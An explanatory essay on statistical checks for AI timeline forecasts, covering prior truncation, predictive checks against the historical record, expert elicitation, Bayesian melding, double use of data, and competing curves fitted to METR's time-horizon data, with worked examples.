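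By October 2026 nobody had recorded a change comparable to the industrial revolution. That's only weak evidence against a model that put the chance of one by 2025 at 10%. Interpolating between Epoch AI's 10% for 2025 and 50% for 2029 gives about 20% by the end of 2026, so the absence of such a change by then would still be weak evidence. The model also counts transformative AI as having arrived once someone can train it, and its effects on the economy might take years to appear.

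### Removing the impossible part

A forecaster whose distribution extends below levels already reached can delete that part and rescale the rest. Statisticians call this truncation. Suppose her requirement is lognormal with a median of 10³³ FLOP and a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude, and suppose that runs of up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP have failed to produce transformative AI. (This figure is only for illustration, and it should be in the same unit as the requirement.) On the base-10 logarithmic scale the cutoff is 26.7, so the share below it is

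F = Φ((26.7 − 33) / 4) = Φ(−1.58) ≈ 0.058

The new median has half of the remaining probability below it, so it is the value that had a share of (1 + F) / 2 = 0.529 below it in the original distribution:

33 + 4 × Φ⁻¹(0.529) ≈ 33.3

The median requirement has therefore roughly doubled, to 2 × 10³³ FLOP. At the recorded growth in effective compute of 10.7x a year, that delays the median arrival by about three months. The 10th percentile rises tenfold, from 10²⁷·⁹ to 10²⁸·⁹ FLOP, which delays the 10th percentile date by about a year. The correction matters quite a lot to someone preparing for early arrival, though a forecaster who reports only the median may conclude that it doesn't matter.

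The same calculation gives very different results for priors that were further off:

| Prior median and standard deviation | Share removed | Median after rescaling | Chance that the next tenfold increase is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³, 4 orders of magnitude | 6% | 2 × 10³³ | 4% |
| 10²⁷, 2 orders of magnitude | 44% | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 35% |
| 10²⁵, 1 order of magnitude | 96% | 10²⁷ | 92% |

The forecaster in the last row was almost certain that transformative AI would have arrived by now. After truncation, none of her probability conflicts with the record, and she is 92% confident that transformative AI will arrive during the next tenfold increase in compute, or within about a year. If it doesn't, she can truncate again and make nearly the same forecast, because rescaling removes the conflict without correcting the mistake that caused it.

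### When truncation is sound

Truncation is a special case of Bayes' rule. It is exactly right if it is certain that a training run above the requirement would have produced the event and that people would have noticed it. Epoch AI's smoother update is better when either condition is doubtful, and both usually are for transformative AI.

The forecaster also needs to have chosen her prior without using the evidence that now rules out part of it. If she set it in 2020 and training runs passed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP later, deleting the 6% is ordinary learning. If she set it after those runs, she gave 6% probability to something she already knew was false. Although 6% is small, she probably chose the standard deviation without considering what it implied for the lower tail, so she should check the upper tail too.

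Rescaling must also preserve the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities, which is easy to get wrong. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much work AI can ever automate. Under the equation in *GATE*, the planner discards each possible limit as the economy passes it and divides the other probabilities by their sum. Epoch AI's documentation gives an example with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it never stops. Once automation passes half, the documentation's example splits the discarded 50% evenly between the other two possibilities, giving 55% and 45%. The equation gives 60% and 40%. The even split raises the probability of the less likely possibility more than the evidence supports.

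In a model with several uncertain inputs, discarding whole simulations that contradict the present is better than truncating one input. A simulation in which transformative AI arrives in 2024 might combine a low requirement with very fast growth in spending. Discarding such simulations makes both less probable, whereas truncating the requirement leaves the prior on spending growth unchanged.

Forecasters should report the share of simulations they removed next to the rescaled forecast, because nothing else shows the conflict once those simulations are gone. In the invented training-cost example, deleting the 8% of simulations above world output would leave many just below it, and a reader who saw only the remaining simulations might think the growth prior was fine.

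Truncation can even hide a programming error. In August 2023, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made the Direct Approach produce extremely low compute requirements in a small percentage of simulations. Counting the simulated requirements that fell below the compute used in past training runs would have been an easy way to find it. If the program had deleted those requirements and rescaled the rest, the output would have looked normal and the bug would have stayed in the code.

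## What follows when a model fails or passes

When a model fails the check, a forecaster can look for a coding error, question the equations, change the prior on one input, add a correlation between inputs, or keep the model as it is and explain why. It makes sense to try these in roughly that order, because nobody can choose a sensible prior for a program that doesn't do what its author intended. The forecaster can also delete the impossible simulations, but this rarely removes the cause.

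### Responses to a failure

Gelman and colleagues describe an election forecast that some of them produced for *The Economist* in 2020. At one point their model gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote, which seemed too high given what was known at the time. They found bugs in the code, and the model had made opinion in different states too weakly correlated. Fixing these problems only lowered the probability to 98%, partly because the team had already tested an earlier version on three past elections. The coding errors in the AI 2027 timelines model and in Epoch AI's Direct Approach also went unnoticed until somebody looked at an odd result.

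If the code is right but no setting of the inputs reproduces the record, the equations are probably wrong. The AI 2027 model, for example, didn't properly allow for discoveries getting harder. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model's successor, says the forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. Adjusting the priors wouldn't have helped, because no input represented the missing effect.

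New equations usually bring new inputs, which also need priors. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses 8 in its own alternative. According to the paper, a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit.

Changing one prior is the most tempting repair, because it's easy and nearly always works. In the invented training-cost example, where one growth rate applies for ten years, 8% of simulations end with a training run that costs more than the world's annual output. Here are three ways to reduce that share to 1% or less:

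| Version | 90% interval for yearly growth | Median cost in year 10 | Simulations above world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5x to 6x | $295 billion | 8% |
| Narrower interval | 2.0x to 4.6x | $295 billion | 1% |
| Lower median | 1.0x to 4.1x | $6.5 billion | 1% |
| Only a fifth of the variance persists | 1.5x to 6x | $295 billion | 0.4% |

All three repairs satisfy the limit, and none conflicts with recorded growth of 2.5x a year. But lowering the median makes the typical forecast 45 times smaller. The forecaster can't tell from the failed check which repair to choose, so she needs a reason related to training costs. For instance, she might have learned that her interval described single years and not the decade. If she chooses a repair only because it removes the tail, she has chosen a forecast almost at random.

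The same applies to correlations, since a negative one can also shrink an embarrassing tail. The AI Futures Model includes a deliberate correlation between its inputs for how fast AI systems improve at coding and at choosing research directions. In 17% of all its simulations, progress after the automation of AI research accelerates at least as sharply as in the old model. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Some of that difference comes from the correlation, and some from inputs that matter both before and after the coder arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters who built the model, isn't sure that the pattern is right. He points out that if the coder arrives late, developers will have accumulated far more computing power, which could make the final stage very fast.

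Finally, the forecaster may decide that the comparison is wrong rather than the model, as Cotra did when she set algorithmic progress below the rate recorded for image classifiers. This is legitimate if the forecaster publishes the mismatch, the reason for accepting it and the size of the adjustment. Eli Lifland similarly adjusts the output of the AI Futures Model. With his inputs, the median date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's whole coding staff, is late 2030. His own median is mid-2032, mostly because he suspects mistakes he can't identify and thinks training data might run short. A reader who trusts the model more than Lifland does can undo the adjustment.

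### Asking about outcomes

A forecaster who has to replace a prior may not know what the new one should be. *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (2024) describes one option, which is to ask an expert about observables and have a computer find priors that imply the expert's answers.

Bockting and Bürkner (2025), in *elicito*, describe software that does this. The expert states some facts about the outcome, such as its quartiles. The program guesses a set of prior settings λ, simulates the model, computes the same facts from the simulations and measures the total mismatch:

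L(λ) = Σ w_m D_m(t_m(λ), t̂_m)

Here t̂_m is the expert's m-th statement, t_m(λ) is the matching figure from the simulations, D_m measures the distance between them, and w_m is that statement's weight. The program then shifts λ in the direction that reduces L and repeats until L stops falling.

More than one prior usually matches the expert's judgments. Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search for priors several times from different starting points and showing the expert all the matching priors. If some of them look implausible, the expert hasn't yet given enough information to rule them out.

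Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the largest training run in ten years will cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion, and the cost today is $5 million. A prior with a single annual growth rate between 2.1x and 3.4x, held for the decade, reproduces that range. So does a prior that draws a new rate each year from between 1.3x and 5.6x. For year 5, the first prior gives a range of $220 million to $2.2 billion and the second gives $140 million to $3.6 billion, so asking the expert about year 5 would help show which prior better matches their beliefs.

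Experts can also describe outcomes without stating probabilities. In *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025), an analyst creates a data set of plausible cases by clicking on charts. The program draws 100 samples of 50 cases from it, fits the model to each sample and turns the spread of the fitted values into priors. It then runs a prior predictive check and shows the result beside the analyst's chart. In an example with incomes, the first attempt produces some negative incomes and too many very high ones, so the analyst adds cases to correct this and tries again.

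Xiao and colleagues compared the tool with a standard one that asks about parameters. Their 17 participants knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. They reported more control and confidence with the new tool, and their priors came closer to what they expected, but this doesn't show that the priors were more accurate. The tasks were also about exam scores and the weight of gym members, which are familiar to most people. Nobody has seen the training runs of 2035, so asking about observables may help much less when forecasting them.

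*A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) mentions a simpler variant from earlier work, in which experts chose the most plausible among graphs of hypothetical future samples. A forecaster could do this with simulated cost histories. Another, in *Synthetic Priors* (2026), treats an expert's statement about an expected outcome as a number of imaginary observations. The expert must then decide how much data the opinion is worth, which seems a useful discipline for anyone about to override a short record.

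For AI, choosing whom to ask is also a problem. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, experts in the field give the most valid answers but are scarce. Workshop participants suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, and language models that simulate experts as a third option. Some worried about using language models this way because few people have validated the method. A language model has probably also been trained on accounts of the historical record, so it would be hard to know whether its priors were independent of the data used to check them.

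### Bayesian melding

Experts sometimes hold opinions about a model's inputs that conflict with their opinions about its output. Raftery, Givens and Zeh (1995) faced this in *Inference from a Deterministic Population Dynamics Model for Bowhead Whales*, written to help the International Whaling Commission assess the population. Their model started with the number of whales before commercial hunting, applied birth and death rates, subtracted the recorded catches and returned today's population. Biologists had separate evidence about the inputs and about the present population, so the output effectively had two priors, one implied by the inputs and one stated directly.

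Their first way of combining the two had a flaw, because the result could depend on an arbitrary choice of how to express the quantities. Poole and Raftery (2000), in *Inference for Deterministic Simulation Models*, replaced it with a method called Bayesian melding. If q_in(φ) is the distribution of the output φ that the input priors imply, and q_out(φ) is the one that experts state directly, the combined prior is

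q(φ) ∝ q_in(φ)^w × q_out(φ)^(1−w)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the inputs. To carry the result back to the inputs, the analyst runs the ordinary simulation, gives each run a weight of [q_out(φ) / q_in(φ)]^(1−w), and resamples the runs in proportion to these weights.

In the training-cost example, the growth prior implies a year-10 cost between $290 million and $300 trillion. If the forecaster's direct judgment is $10 billion to $1 trillion and she weights the two equally, the melded range is $5 billion to $2.5 trillion. The growth interval shrinks from 1.5x–6x to 2.0x–3.7x, and only one simulation in 10,000 exceeds world output. If she instead puts a weight of 0.8 on the inputs, the share of simulations exceeding world output is 0.5%.

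The weights add up to 1 so that melding two identical priors returns the same prior. Multiplying them without weights would produce a narrower prior even though the forecaster had learned nothing. Someone still has to choose w, and melding can also hide a conflict between the priors. If they barely overlapped, the formula would return a compromise that neither supports, so the forecaster should compare them first and look for the cause of any large gap.

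### Using the data twice

Gelman and colleagues point out that prior predictive checks rely on simulations, so an analyst can refine a model without using the data more than once. But a forecaster who adjusts her priors until the simulations match a recorded series has fitted the model to that series by hand, with no rule for how much weight the series should get.

Using the same record twice makes the forecast too narrow, as the training-cost example shows. Suppose recorded growth is 2.5x a year with a log error of 0.15. Updating the original growth prior on this record by Bayes' rule narrows its 90% interval to between 2.0x and 3.2x. If the forecaster first tunes her prior by hand to that interval and then updates it on the same record, the interval narrows further, to between 2.1x and 3.0x. Over ten years, this reduces the ratio of the top of the cost range to the bottom from about 100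 to about 30. A forecaster who only tunes by hand, without a formal fit, avoids this mistake, but she can't cite the match with history as evidence for her model either.

An analyst who checks a model, dislikes the result and improves the model would have kept the first version if different data had given a result she liked. The final version therefore depends on the data in a way that her stated uncertainty doesn't include. Gelman and colleagues admit that this applies to their election forecast, since they might never have looked for the bugs if the 99% figure hadn't bothered them. Averaging the new model with the old one wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody wants to include the buggy version. They still think a model that has survived severe tests deserves more trust than an untested model registered in advance.

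In *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, a 2024 reply to a reader, Gelman wrote that corrections for model selection would be fairly minor in his own applied work. He compares selecting models badly and then correcting for it statistically to making a mess and cleaning it up. He would rather start with a reasonable model and rely on several starting points, cross-validation, new data and external validation.

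This is good advice, but it's less reassuring for AI forecasts than for elections. Pollsters publish new surveys every week of a campaign, whereas the METR report that the AI 2027 model used had only 11 data points, all from one rising trend. Almost any smooth curve would easily pass a test that leaves out one point and predicts it from its neighbours.

One practical safeguard is to hold out some years, for instance by adjusting the priors to data up to 2022 and checking the simulations against 2023 to 2026. This works only once, because if the forecaster changes the model after seeing the result, those years have also been used to fit it. The forecaster may also already know what happened in the held-out years when setting the priors, so only the years after publication give a fully independent test.

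The other safeguard is a dated record of what the forecaster changed, which data prompted each change and how far the forecast moved. The post on the AI Futures Model has some of this, including a note that a correction on January 8 moved the new model's dates slightly later. The record should also give the publication date, because a reader needs both dates to tell which results the forecaster had already seen. According to titotal, Lifland's "May 2025" update of the older model wasn't public until June.

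### Quantities that can't test the model

A model's match with a number is uninformative if the forecaster used that number to set an input. The AI Futures Model has several such numbers. For example, the forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs by taking METR's trend in time horizons, converting its dates into effective compute, and extending the line to the horizon they think such a coder requires. The model therefore agrees with the recent trend in horizons by construction.

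The forecasters also fix two features of the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. The curve reaches 100% at the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and its slope is set to reproduce their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today, so the model would return that estimate whether or not it was correct. The growth of computing power and staff is also an input.

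That leaves mainly later measurements of the same quantities, and these too can no longer test the model once a forecaster has fitted it to them. Kokotajlo would like a series of good studies of how much AI speeds up coding, and says that he would then re-estimate the model's inputs to fit the trend. This is sensible, but somebody should write down the existing model's predictions for those studies before he does.

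Gelman and colleagues mention the extreme case of a wrong model that passes because it reproduces every observed value. A model with 33 inputs and a short record could come fairly close to that.

### Two curves through the same data

Even an honest pass may say very little about the future. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% horizons from before the AI 2027 forecast. One has the superexponential form of that model, with each doubling taking 8.38% less time than the last. The other, called "quadexp", has a growth rate that rises steadily. With t in years from about April 2025, they are

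H₁(t) = 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.0838t / 0.3855)^−7.92

H₂(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(0.1t² + 2.17t)

Each curve has three fitted numbers, and titotal calls the difference in fit negligible. The table compares the curves with METR's figures, counting a month as 167 hours of work.

| Date | Superexponential | Quadexp | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| March 2022 | 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 8 seconds |
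| February 2026 | 48 minutes | 36 minutes | 63 minutes |
| April 2028 | 4 months | 27 hours | |
| End of 2029 | infinite | 6 months | |

The February 2026 result for Claude Opus 4.6 tests both curves, because neither used it. Both predicted too short a horizon. The superexponential curve is closer, but the two differ by only a third, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon spans a factor of 13. The curves won't differ by that factor until early 2028, when the superexponential one is less than two years from reaching infinity. Kokotajlo worries that METR will have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time with human workers. In that case, he says, we might be unable to tell whether horizons are heading for infinity or growing at a steady exponential rate.

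titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit the data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The fastest reached even Lifland's requirement of ten years of human work by mid-2026. METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours that June, so that curve has failed. The slowest levels off at 10 hours, a figure that titotal chose arbitrarily. The record has ruled out one extreme, then, but the remaining curves still disagree about whether the event will ever happen.

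The shape of the trend matters just as much inside a detailed model. Kokotajlo ran the AI Futures Model with three different trends and left his other inputs unchanged. Superexponential growth gives an automated coder in about 2029, and exponential growth gives 2034. Exponential growth with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gives 2030. He adds that the other inputs should perhaps change too, because someone who believes the trend is exponential might also interpret long horizons differently and change the requirement for an automated coder. METR notes that changing only the input for how much easier each doubling gets could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

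A forecaster whose model passes should rerun it with a different trend shape that passes equally well and report both dates. If the dates are decades apart, the historical record doesn't determine the forecast.

### Whether the past binds a changed future

Some forecasters would object to this procedure. They might say that a judgment-based model is a way to write down beliefs about the future. On this view, if AI systems are about to start doing AI research, the next decade will differ from the last one, and fitting the last one well does not count in a model's favour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. It defends modelling as a way to weigh many arguments explicitly, so that other people can see which ones matter and substitute their own guesses.

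History can't refute a forecast of something new, but it can still be used to check the model, because beliefs about how progress works usually have implications for the past too. titotal makes this argument about the research speed-up in the AI 2027 model. Nothing in the equation refers to 2025, so starting the simulation in 2022 should give the same relative speeds. The forecasters also believed that some of the speed-up had already happened, so the model should reproduce it.

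A backcast is a fair test if the proposed mechanism is already at work. If the mechanism starts later, the forecaster can exclude the past from the test, but she has to include the start time in the model as an input with its own prior, and she can't use recent data as evidence for a mechanism that hasn't begun. Lifland's May 2025 update had this problem with recent data. It gave about a 90% chance that growth would eventually become superexponential, but in most simulations growth stayed exponential until horizons reached some threshold. titotal objected that the recent acceleration in METR's data could no longer support the curve, because growth in those simulations was still exponential when the acceleration happened.

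A claim that the future will differ can often be tested through its other consequences. Kokotajlo thinks that horizons grew faster from 2024 because companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. He argues that they can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training compute. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average from about the end of 2025, or whenever reinforcement learning reached that share. He also points out that scores on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, although nobody expects those to be superexponential. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the acceleration in horizons was the start of a superexponential curve. Anyone with the right records could check both arguments.
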